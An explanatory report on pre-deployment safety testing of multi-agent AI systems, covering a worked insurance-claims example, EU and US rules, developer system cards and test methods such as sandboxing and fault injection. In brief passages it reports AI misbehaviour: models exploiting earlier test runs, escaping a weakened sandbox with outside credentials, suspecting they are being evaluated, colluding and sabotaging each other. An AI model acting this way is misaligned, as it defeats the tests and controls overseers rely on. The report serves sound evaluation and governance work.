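# Pre-deployment safety testing requirements for multi-agent AI systems

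## What a multi-agent system is and how a safety test of one works

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages, share an environment or act on each other's outputs. Companies use these systems to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some have begun to let agents negotiate and spend money. Pre-deployment safety testing means finding out how often a system causes harm, while nothing real is at stake, and deciding whether harm is rare enough to release the system. Testing a multi-agent system is harder than testing a single agent because harm can arise from interactions between agents that each behave acceptably alone.

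### Agents, and six of them in an insurance office

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to predict the next word, and so able to follow written instructions) that runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to proceed with its task, acts through its tools, and observes the result, then starts again. The model does the planning, while ordinary software turns its text into actions, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and feeds the results back in as new text. "Plans" here means only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

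Two agents form a system when one can affect what the other does or knows. It may do this through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one agent writes and the other reads. Even two running copies of one model with the same instructions count as two agents, because each has its own record of what it has seen.

A hypothetical insurer, for example, might use six agents to handle storm damage claims. The intake agent reads the customer's form, photographs and receipts and opens a claim file. The coverage agent checks the policy. The fraud agent looks for signs that the claim is false. The valuation agent estimates what the repair should cost, the approval agent approves the estimate or passes the claim to a human, and the payment agent transfers the money. All six read and write the same claim files, and they share a table of prices the insurer has recently paid for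 each kind of repair.

Allianz has run a real system much like this in Australia since July 2025. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, seven agents handle claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner starts the work, other agents check coverage, weather, fraud and data security, one sets the payout, and an audit agent writes a summary for a person, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish in less than five minutes. Allianz deliberately limited the system to claims under 500 Australian dollars and kept a human decision on every payment. The invented insurer has removed that decision for most claims, so its testing needs to find errors that a person might have caught.

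Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found in mid-2026 that companies seldom build systems in which agents go back and forth with each other. More often, one agent hands a case to the next, and only one is active at a time.

### Three arrangements

In an orchestrator arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the job among subagents and combines their results. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a programming tool in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that run in parallel. The insurer could set up its office this way too, with the intake agent calling on the other five as each claim requires. The orchestrator is the weak point. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that subagents generally do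 not see the full task, so when the orchestrator divides the work badly, the mistake reaches all of them.

Peers in a shared workspace have no agent in charge. They coordinate through messages or only through shared files. People may work in the same space, as in the teams that Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes. The six claims agents described above are peers of this kind. Some of them never exchange a message but still affect each other, because one changes the price table and another reads it.

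Agents with different owners can also meet in a market. The insurer's valuation agent might ask for bids from roofing firms, each with its own bidding agent. The agents' goals then conflict, which introduces failures such as bluffing and tacit price-fixing that Reid and colleagues attribute to divergent interests. Such markets do not fully exist yet. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but humans still negotiate on the suppliers' side.

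### Who can test the whole system

A system-level test covers all the agents together, arranged as they will be in deployment. Whether anyone can carry out such a test depends on who controls the agents, and the three tiers of governance in the 2026 Australian report help to answer that question.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. That organisation can copy the whole system into a sandbox, a closed environment where the agents' actions cannot affect the outside world, and let the agents interact for many rounds.

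Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. No member can test the whole system alone, because it can neither inspect the other members' agents nor copy them into its own sandbox. The members can test jointly if their agreement requires it and somebody provides a common test environment. Otherwise, each member can build stand-ins for the other agents, but the test results are then only as good as the guesses used to build them.

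*Open environments* have no common authority, and an agent may meet any other agent on the internet. Nobody can test the whole system because nobody knows which agents belong to it. A company can still test its own agent against the most hostile agent it can build. The company learns much less from watching outside agents in a trial, because they may hold back an ability during the trial and use it afterwards.

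A system can move from one tier to another without any decision by its owner. If a customer files a claim through an AI browser, an agent that the insurer does not control has joined the system. Reid and colleagues place Allianz's claims agents under federated governance, among services that customers or their AI browsers connect to on the company's terms. If a rule requires a test of the whole system, an organisation can therefore comply on its own only under singular governance, and perhaps not even then once customers bring their own agents.

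### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The claims office example shows how a group of agents can be unsafe even when no agent breaks a rule.

The valuation agent starts from the price table and adjusts for what the photographs show. The approval agent approves any estimate within 5% of the table and sends the rest to a human. Each evening the payment agent enters the day's average payment in the table, so that the table keeps up with the market. Suppose that after a hailstorm the valuation agent estimates 3% above the table every day, perhaps because fresh damage looks worse in photographs. A roof that costs 10,000 dollars to repair brings a payment of 10,300 on the first day. The payment agent enters that figure in the table, so the same damage brings 10,609 on the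 second day. On day n the payment is 10,000 × 1.03ⁿ dollars, which is 12,668 on day eight and 18,061 on day twenty. The approval agent approves all of these estimates because each is within 5% of that day's table.

Each agent passes when tested alone. The valuation agent is off by 3% against a fixed table, which is within its tolerance. The approval agent stops every estimate that strays too far, and the payment agent pays the approved sum and keeps accurate books. The fault is in the loop from estimate to payment to table and back to estimate, which no single agent contains. A tester could find it with the valuation agent alone only by feeding the agent's estimates back into the table, which amounts to rebuilding the rest of the system.

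Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure shared-understanding drift, in which the agents' common reference moves away from the facts even though each agent reasons validly from what it has. Drift has no first error to find, but other failures do. In an example from the 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K", and the purchasing, production and logistics agents all act on the wrong figure. Better tests of the forecasting agent might have caught that misreading, whereas more care with the individual claims agents would not have caught the drift.

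### One test from start to finish

To detect the drifting prices, the insurer's testers write a *scenario* in which thirty days of claims from simulated customers follow a hailstorm. They keep the true cost of each repair in a file that the agents cannot open.

Next they fix the *starting state*. The claim files are empty, the price table is correct, and the agents have no memory of earlier tests. A clean start keeps earlier runs from affecting the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the file history from earlier runs. Everything else should match the planned deployment, including the models, their instructions, their tools and the safeguards around them. Reid and colleagues warn that a reworded instruction or an added tool in effect makes a different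 agent.

Then the system runs. An *episode* is one complete test run, from the fixed starting state to a stopping point. Here it stops after thirty rounds, a round being one day's claims. The testers keep a full *record* of it: the messages between agents, the tool calls, every version of the price table and the bank ledger. (Anthropic's words for an episode and its record are "trial" and "transcript".)

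A *grader* decides whether the episode contained a failure. The grader can be a program, an AI model or a person. In this test a failure is any payment more than 25% above the true cost of the repair, so a short program is enough. It should check the ledger rather than rely on what the agents wrote about their work. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, a booking agent reports that a flight is booked, but it has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. For vaguer harms, such as unfair treatment of a customer, the testers would need either people, who are slow and expensive, or an AI model whose verdicts they have first compared with people's. Graders also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected the answer 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. After Anthropic corrected the test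 and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score was 95%.

A single episode is weak evidence because language models behave differently from run to run, even when the starting state is identical. In many simulated months, some of the valuation agent's errors will favor one side and some the other, and they will cancel out. The testers therefore run 200 episodes. If six contain a failure, the *failure rate*, the share of episodes in which the defined harm occurs, is 3%.

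That rate comes from a simulation, and real storms will differ. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment, with a larger factor where the simulation is a poorer guide to reality. A factor of two would give 6%. They offer no method for calculating the factor, so it is a matter of judgement.

The last part of the test is the *pass criterion*, a rule fixed before testing that turns the results into a decision on whether to deploy. An *absolute threshold* limits the failure rate. If the limit is 1 in 100 episodes, the insurer's system does not pass, because it failed in 3% of them. A *ratio threshold* limits the failure rate divided by that of a *baseline*, which may be a single agent that does the whole job, an earlier version of the system or a human team. If the previous version also failed in 3% of episodes, the ratio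 is 1.0, and a limit of 1.1 lets the new system through. The two rules thus lead to opposite decisions on the same 200 episodes. Whether 200 episodes are enough for either rule is a separate statistical question.

### Four choices in any requirement

Whoever writes a testing requirement has to settle the test type, the episode length, the coverage and the pass criterion.

The *test type* is the kind of test the developer must run. It may cover single agents or the whole system, under ordinary conditions or with deliberate faults, and may run in stages from simulation to a small pilot. One type is *red-teaming*, in which people or automated attackers try to make the system fail. Its usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that cause the harmful outcome.

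*Episode length* is how long an episode lasts, measured in rounds of interaction, hours or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). If the insurer had used episodes of seven rounds, it would have missed its problem, because on day seven the payment for the roof is 12,299 dollars, just under the failure threshold.

*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of tools, channels, agents, scenarios or attack types that the tests have exercised. A coverage percentage can be interpreted only if the set is named. For example, six agents make fifteen pairs, and a test could exercise all fifteen through messages but miss the payment agent's entries in the price table, the only channel through which the prices drift.

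The *pass criterion* has to include the harm, the limit and the episode length, along with the baseline if the limit is a ratio. With a lean of 3% a day, the claims system has a failure rate of zero in seven-round episodes but may well have a failure rate of 3% in thirty-round episodes. It would then meet a limit of "1 in 100 episodes" at the shorter length and exceed it at the longer one.

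## What laws, standards and developers require before deployment

The main AI laws of the European Union and the United States do not yet require companies to test their agents together before release. The closest requirement is in the EU's AI Act and starts to apply in December 2027. Most other documents are either binding rules for single models or non-binding guidance on agents.

This section examines whether each document is binding, whether it mentions interacting agents, and whether it specifies a type of test, an episode length or a numerical pass criterion. None of the laws or pledges sets a numerical limit on how often a system may cause harm.

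### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on the companies ("providers") that put high-risk AI systems on the market. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose", according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

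This passage is the closest these laws come to a pass criterion. "Prior defined" means that the provider must set the rule before it sees the results, and a "probabilistic" threshold is presumably a limit on how often something goes wrong. But the provider chooses the threshold. It could pick 1 in 100, 1 in 10, or a ratio to last year's version, and it would comply as long as it could defend the choice as appropriate. Article 9 doesn't specify how long a test episode must last, but it does require testing to ensure that the system performs "consistently", which is hard to show with one short run. Tests in real-world conditions are optional.

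It is unclear whether the duty covers a group of agents. Article 9 does not mention agents, and the only "interaction" it refers to is between the Act's own requirements. But providers must identify the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks. If one company sells six agents as one product, the product is probably the system. A price table whose errors feed back into it is a foreseeable risk, at least once someone has described it, so the test would have to include that loop. If the six agents come from six companies, there are six systems and six providers, and none of the providers is clearly required to test the whole. Both readings are inferences from the wording, and there may not be an official answer soon.

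That answer would normally come from harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out a law's requirements. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Providers have no official text that explains what a suitable probabilistic threshold is.

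The missing standards are one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. These dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a good deal for multi-agent systems, because Reid and colleagues hold that rewording an instruction or adding a tool in effect makes a different agent. It is unclear whether a court would consider a reworded instruction a significant change of design.

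Article 9 would not apply to the invented insurer with the drifting prices, because the list of sensitive uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims for storm-damaged roofs. The insurer's claims office could overpay by 80% on the twentieth day, and the company would have had no duty under this article to look for the fault.

### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models of a small number of companies. Providers must evaluate each model with up-to-date methods and carry out and document adversarial testing. Unlike Article 9, Article 55 makes red-teaming an explicit duty, and its requirements already apply. They took effect in August 2025, and according to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine the companies since August 2026. However, the duty applies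 to the model, regardless of what system of agents somebody later builds from it.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) gives the details. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

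The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI models or systems, as well as failed coordination or conflict with them. Signatories must consider this list when they identify risks, but they do not have to observe several agents interacting in a shared environment. A developer could plausibly address collusion by sending a single model a scripted invitation to collude and recording its answer. Signatories must also keep a description, as far as they know, of how the model fits into larger AI systems and how the software components feed into each other, but they can meet this requirement without testing.

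The Code is more demanding about the quality of tests. To show that an evaluation is sound, a developer may point to large enough samples, statistical power (the chance that a test detects an effect that is really there) and repeated runs under varied conditions. The developer should also show that results carry over to real use, for instance by documenting how the test environment differs from it. The developer decides how large samples should be and how long runs should last. It also writes its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", its rules for judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

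The Code contains something like a ratio threshold. A developer need not publish a summary of its model report if it can classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already counts as safe. This limit amounts to a ratio of about 1, but the definition includes no failure rate or other measured quantity. The comparison is also only between models. If a company finds a new way to connect six copies of a model that has already qualified, there is no new model to compare, and the new risk lies entirely in the connections.

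### State laws and a White House accord

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. California's law requires developers to explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. It defines the harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, but gives no figure for how likely that harm may be. Most failures between agents in an office would cause far less harm than this.

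These duties overlap enough with the European ones that one document can cover both. The evaluation group METR drew on the EU Code and SB 53 when it wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer with chapters on outside assessors and monitoring after release.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, cites reports of agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Several of those incidents involved agents acting together. The sponsors' laws regulate model developers, but neither California's nor New York's requires them to test groups of agents.

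No US federal law requires pre-deployment safety testing of multi-agent AI systems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page text, one page of it signatures, that calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) that the country is sticking with self-regulation.

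The accord sets no test type, length or limit, so the outside auditor can only check whether a company's own controls work. The auditor can examine a system-level test if those controls include one, but the four commitments don't require the company to add one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* judged that the commitments go little further than the companies' earlier promises. It saw more potential in the accord's provision for regular meetings to establish standards and best practices. Companies whose agents will interact in markets could use these meetings to agree on a shared test environment, which no single company can supply. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

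### Guidance and private standards

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of safety institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. In July 2026 it issued *Best Practice*, which advises outside evaluators on automated tests of language models, mostly of what a model can do. *Best Practice* explicitly excludes agentic evaluations and red-teaming. It also excludes the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore omits most of what an evaluator would need to measure the failure rate of a group of agents and decide whether that rate is low enough.

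Some of its advice still applies, as the network points out for agentic tests. Evaluators who use an AI model to grade results should first check its grades against human ones on a representative sample. If they compare a system with a baseline, the baseline figure must be statistically robust too. The second point is easy to neglect when the threshold is a ratio. Suppose the insurer had tested the old version in only 30 episodes and seen one failure. A second failure would have doubled the denominator of the new version's ratio.

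For agents, the network refers evaluators to other work, including AI 800-2, a draft on automated evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, so more specific American guidance may follow.

Singapore recommends the right test more clearly than the others do. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to test agents individually and together, because new behaviour can emerge when they work as a group. The framework is voluntary and does not set an episode length or an acceptable failure rate.

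OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software weaknesses, keeps a separate list of security threats to agentic applications. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* identifies goal hijacking, rogue agents and poisoned memory as risks that agents add. The OWASP list also includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. Testers can use the list to measure coverage, by counting how many of the threats the red team has tried, but not to set a pass criterion, because it doesn't state how often an attack may succeed.

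AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying AI agents, requires outside testing at least every quarter but doesn't set a minimum length for each test. A company could comply with four five-minute tests a year, all of which would miss a fault that takes eight simulated days to appear.

The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Binding? | Names interacting agents? | Sets test types? | Sets episode length? | Sets numerical pass criterion? |
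|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Testing before release; real-world tests optional | No | Requires one; the provider picks the number |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | No | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, as a source of risk | Model evaluation | No | No; the developer writes its own criteria |
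| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | No | No | No | No; the developer sets its own thresholds |
| White House accord | No | No | Outside audit of controls | No | No |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes | Tests of agents singly and together | No | No |
| Safety institutes' best practice | No | No | Automated tests of models | No | No |
| OWASP's agentic list | No | Yes | No | No | No |

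The column for episode length is empty because none of these documents sets one, even for one kind of system. This is more surprising than the lack of agreed failure rates. People differ on how much harm is tolerable, so they can be expected to disagree about failure rates, but the right episode length depends mostly on the technical question of how long faults take to show.

### What developers test

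Because the rules require so little, much depends on what developers choose to do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies have published policies on how they evaluate their models for severe risks. Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A model's system card is the best public evidence of what the company examined before deciding to release it.

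In August 2026, very few of the tests reported in developers' system cards involved more than one agent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, counted only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards. These were a set of basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses. The count covers system cards in general, including OpenAI's and Google's as they stood that month. Neither kind of evaluation was designed to test whether a planned deployment is safe. The capability tests measure what agents can achieve together, and the vending contest pits a model against rivals in one simulated market.

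News coverage of a later card gives no reason to think that Anderson's count is out of date. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping, and it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, also tested the model before release. All the results in the article describe a model apparently working alone. This is only weak evidence that the card included no tests of groups, since journalists tend to pick out striking results.

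As with the claims office, whether the new model passes the sandbox test depends on the pass criterion. It misbehaved in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the earlier Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its rate is 0.94 times that of Opus 5.5, so it would meet a limit of 1.1 times the earlier model's rate. Measured against Mythos 5, the ratio is 0.08, which looks like a large improvement. The model would fail an absolute threshold of 1 in 100. However, the sandbox was deliberately weak and most of its tasks rewarded escape, so the 3.1% rate does not estimate how often the model would misbehave at work, and an absolute limit for this test would have to allow for that.

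Anthropic studies groups of agents in research published separately from its system cards. In August it published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments where Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged each other. Where such results are published matters for a testing requirement, because readers of a system card can ask why the company released the model despite them. A research article isn't tied to a release decision and can appear months before or after one. Requiring developers to report multi-agent tests in the system card would connect the results to that decision, with little extra work because the experiments already exist.

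### A thousand agents for 28.7 hours

Anthropic's largest public run of a multi-agent team dates from 9 November 2026. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,000 agents to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. In September, a researcher and dozens of agents had written the proof in Lean in 11 days, using a specialised platform that tracked which pieces were unfinished. The 1,000 agents had neither the platform nor a researcher to direct them.

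The system had a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the September work. It used an orchestrator arrangement, with one lead agent and 999 helpers sharing a code repository and a database. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the September run, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

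There were three safety measures. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier, which sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, checked every command and file edit before it took effect. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. In an earlier setup, the agents had shared one machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. This is an ordinary system-level failure, but testing one agent would not have revealed it.

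Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment and conclude that such teams can reach ambitious goals within carefully designed boundaries. The run is impressive evidence of what teams can do, but it leaves most safety questions open. The grader checked proofs, so "pass" meant that the mathematics was right. There was only one full-scale episode, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The agents shared a goal, had no money to spend and dealt with no outsiders, so the conditions for price-fixing or for bad data from a customer never arose. The classifier and the monitor provide valuable limits on damage while the system runs, but a company that relies on them still has to find out how often they miss something.

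The way the team organised itself is relevant to writing coverage requirements. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, reports that the lead created five database tables within ten minutes, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. After about 27 minutes, it postponed 47 of the statements as too hard for the time allowed and moved nearly all the helpers to ten others. It later assigned about 750 helpers to the hardest part, which they split into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep, and helpers increasingly created their own subtasks.

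None of this structure existed before the run. A tester listing channels in advance would have written "database" and marked it as tested as soon as one agent wrote to it. The channels that mattered were the five tables and whatever the agents put in them. When agents build their own channels, testers can settle the list only after a trial run, and they may have to revise it if the agents organise themselves differently in the next run.

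### Should rules contain numbers?

Article 9 already requires providers to set a threshold before they test, so the argument is mainly about who chooses the number. Those who want the rule itself to set it have two good reasons. An inspector can easily check whether 6 failures in 200 episodes exceed a limit of 1 in 100, whereas "appropriate to the intended purpose" leaves a company's lawyers much room to argue. A common limit would also let buyers and regulators compare systems.

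If a company does not state its pass criterion in advance, it can change the criterion with each new model and outsiders cannot detect the change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reviewed the system card for Mythos 5.2 and agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk. But he objected that nobody outside the company could tell which result would have counted as reaching it. He made the same complaint about hacking and called such assessments "a function of vibes".

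The same review shows that people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold when the policy has no rule for uncertainty. Anthropic did set a ratio threshold for one risk, that its models would double the pace of its own AI research compared with the earlier pace. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could not know this, because 32 of 100 recalculations came out at two or more. The model passes if only the best estimate has to be below two, but not if the whole interval does. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

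Opponents of fixed numbers argue that such numbers become outdated, and their best example is the AI Act. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would come under the rules. In a statement in the *AI Act Documents* collection, they wrote that the threshold may have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but might soon become inadequate. The drafting process also dropped key performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and said that companies should not expect any in the final version. It tightened the reporting duties instead.

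Training compute is a weaker example than it looks, because it is an input that grows with every generation of models and was only ever a stand-in for danger. A limit on harm, such as one wrongful payment in 1,000 claims, will mean the same in 2030 as it does now. But if a company goes from 1,000 claims a year to a million, the same rate produces 1,000 wrongful payments instead of one. The limit may then need to be stricter, which is a reason to review it on a schedule.

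The more serious objection seems to be that evaluators would design tests to meet the number. The safety institutes' network warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards what a machine can score easily and away from what they want to know. A legal limit would create stronger pressure, since a product launch would depend on meeting it. The models may add to the problem. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low failure rate in the test would then be less reassuring than it appears.

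A company can meet a limit more simply by running shorter test episodes, which works even without the drift in the claims office. If a system has a constant daily risk that adds up to a 3% chance of failure over thirty days, its chance of failure over seven days is 1 − 0.97^(7/30), or about 0.7%, which is within a limit of 1 in 100. The company could pass without cheating, just by choosing the cheaper test. Supporters of numerical limits can answer that the rule should also fix the episode length, and that an outside tester should keep the scenarios secret, as the network advises for benchmark questions. Both remedies are sensible, but they make the rule longer and more specific to one kind of system.

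A failure limit that is right for a scheduling assistant would be reckless for a payment system, and scholarship on the AI Act, such as *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, seeks controls in proportion to the risk. Rules can set different numbers for different levels of risk. The Commission's Code does this for incident reporting. Signatories must report within two days of learning that their model helped to disrupt critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A schedule of permitted failure rates could take the same form, and financial regulators already include numerical limits in their rules for electronic trading.

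A regulator can apply a deadline by checking the date, but to apply a failure rate, the regulator and the company need to agree on the scenarios, the grader, the episode length and the treatment of uncertainty. No law or standard in the table settles any of these for groups of agents. Today, two companies could both report 1 failure in 1,000 episodes after tests that have almost nothing in common.

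## Controlled experiments: which kinds of test are needed

Singapore advises developers to test agents both individually and together, but "together" could mean anything from two agents exchanging one message to six agents working through a month of claims. The fullest published scheme of test types comes from the Gradient Institute. Reid et al. (2025) divided testing into four stages, and Reid et al. (2026) added a longer list of faults for testers to introduce on purpose. The scheme is guidance with invented examples, so the evidence for it has to come from other people's experiments.

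### Four stages

The scheme begins with simulation and probing. In simulation, testers place the real agents in a simplified world, where an ordinary program or another language model produces the events they respond to. For the insurer, a short program could generate a month of storm claims in seconds. Testers track how the agents' behaviour changes from round to round, and can rerun the month with a reworded instruction or twice as many agents to see how much the results change. Probing takes less work because the agents need not interact. To test whether several agents tend to make the same mistakes, testers show each of them the same forged receipts and count how often they all miss the same one. To test whether an agent gives way to a majority, they ask it a question and attach wrong answers that they have invented and attributed to its peers.

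Simulations miss whatever the testers simplified away. A valuation agent may do well with three tools in simulation but choose badly when it has thirty in deployment. If the simulation uses only tidy digital forms, it won't reveal any trouble the agent has with a photograph of a crumpled receipt.

The next kind of test is sandboxed testing, in which testers assemble the whole system with its real software, permissions and safeguards, but cut it off from the outside world. The thirty-day test of the claims office is an example, and its main result is a failure rate. Sandboxes are difficult to calibrate. A sandbox can resemble insurance in general without resembling this insurer's customers, and adding detail does not necessarily help, because each added detail must also be accurate. Ordinary sandbox runs also often miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes, a test of 200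 episodes has an 82% chance of missing it.

In a pilot, the system does real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human supervision. The insurer might accept claims from one town and have a clerk confirm every payment. It would learn how real customers and staff behave, and whether the failure rate from the sandbox was about right. But Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision can hide coordination problems. In the claims office, it would hide the drifting prices completely, because a clerk who corrects an inflated payment also keeps the wrong figure out of the price table, so the loop never starts. The insurer could avoid this by running a copy of the agents on a second price table that contains their uncorrected figures.

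The last stage is full deployment with monitoring, which comes too late to inform the decision to release. Monitors check for known failures, while complaints and human checks may reveal unknown ones. A pre-deployment rule can at most require the monitoring to be ready.

Each stage also checks the one before it. If the failure rate is 3% in the sandbox and 5% in the pilot, Reid and colleagues would have testers find out why before continuing. They do not specify how large a difference should stop the process, so a rule based on their scheme would need to set that threshold.

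### Faults on purpose

Some failures have triggers that rarely occur in testing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) argues for fault injection because communication faults can be too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Testers run a scenario normally, run it again with one deliberate fault, and compare the two. Because runs vary, they need many such pairs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to other tools, and keeps matching records of the normal and faulty runs.

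The 2026 list of faults from Reid and colleagues includes unavailable subagents, corrupted outputs, late responses and tools that contradict each other. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds requests that go to the wrong agent and tool responses that are plausible but wrong. For each fault, testers measure whether the system contains it, recovers from it or makes it worse.

At the insurer, testers might switch off the fraud agent for a day. The approval agent should hold that day's claims, but it may treat the absence of a warning as clearance and approve them all. They might also add a zero to an estimate. The approval agent's 5% limit would stop that claim. Adding a zero to the price table is more dangerous, because the valuation and approval agents both rely on it.

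Reid and colleagues suggest testing the case of the forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K" as "105K" by injecting the wrong figure and adding up the money that the purchasing, production and logistics agents then waste. The testers would also give the resulting plans to a human manager and measure how long the manager takes to trace them back to the error.

Fault injection does not by itself give a failure rate for deployment, because the testers decide how often the fault occurs. Suppose the claims system pays a fraudulent claim in 30% of episodes when the fraud agent is down, and the fraud agent is down in 1% of real months. This fault then adds about 0.3 percentage points to the monthly failure rate. The 1% has to come from operating records, which a new system does not have. Fault injection also helps little with the price drift, because the drift starts without any fault.

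Counting the faults a system survives can also be misleading. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent had different information in each. Suppose the approval agent approves a corrupted estimate. If it had already opened the roofer's invoice, which showed the right figure, the agent is at fault and a better model might help. If no document it could access contradicted the estimate, the office lacks a check, and a better agent would probably make the same mistake.

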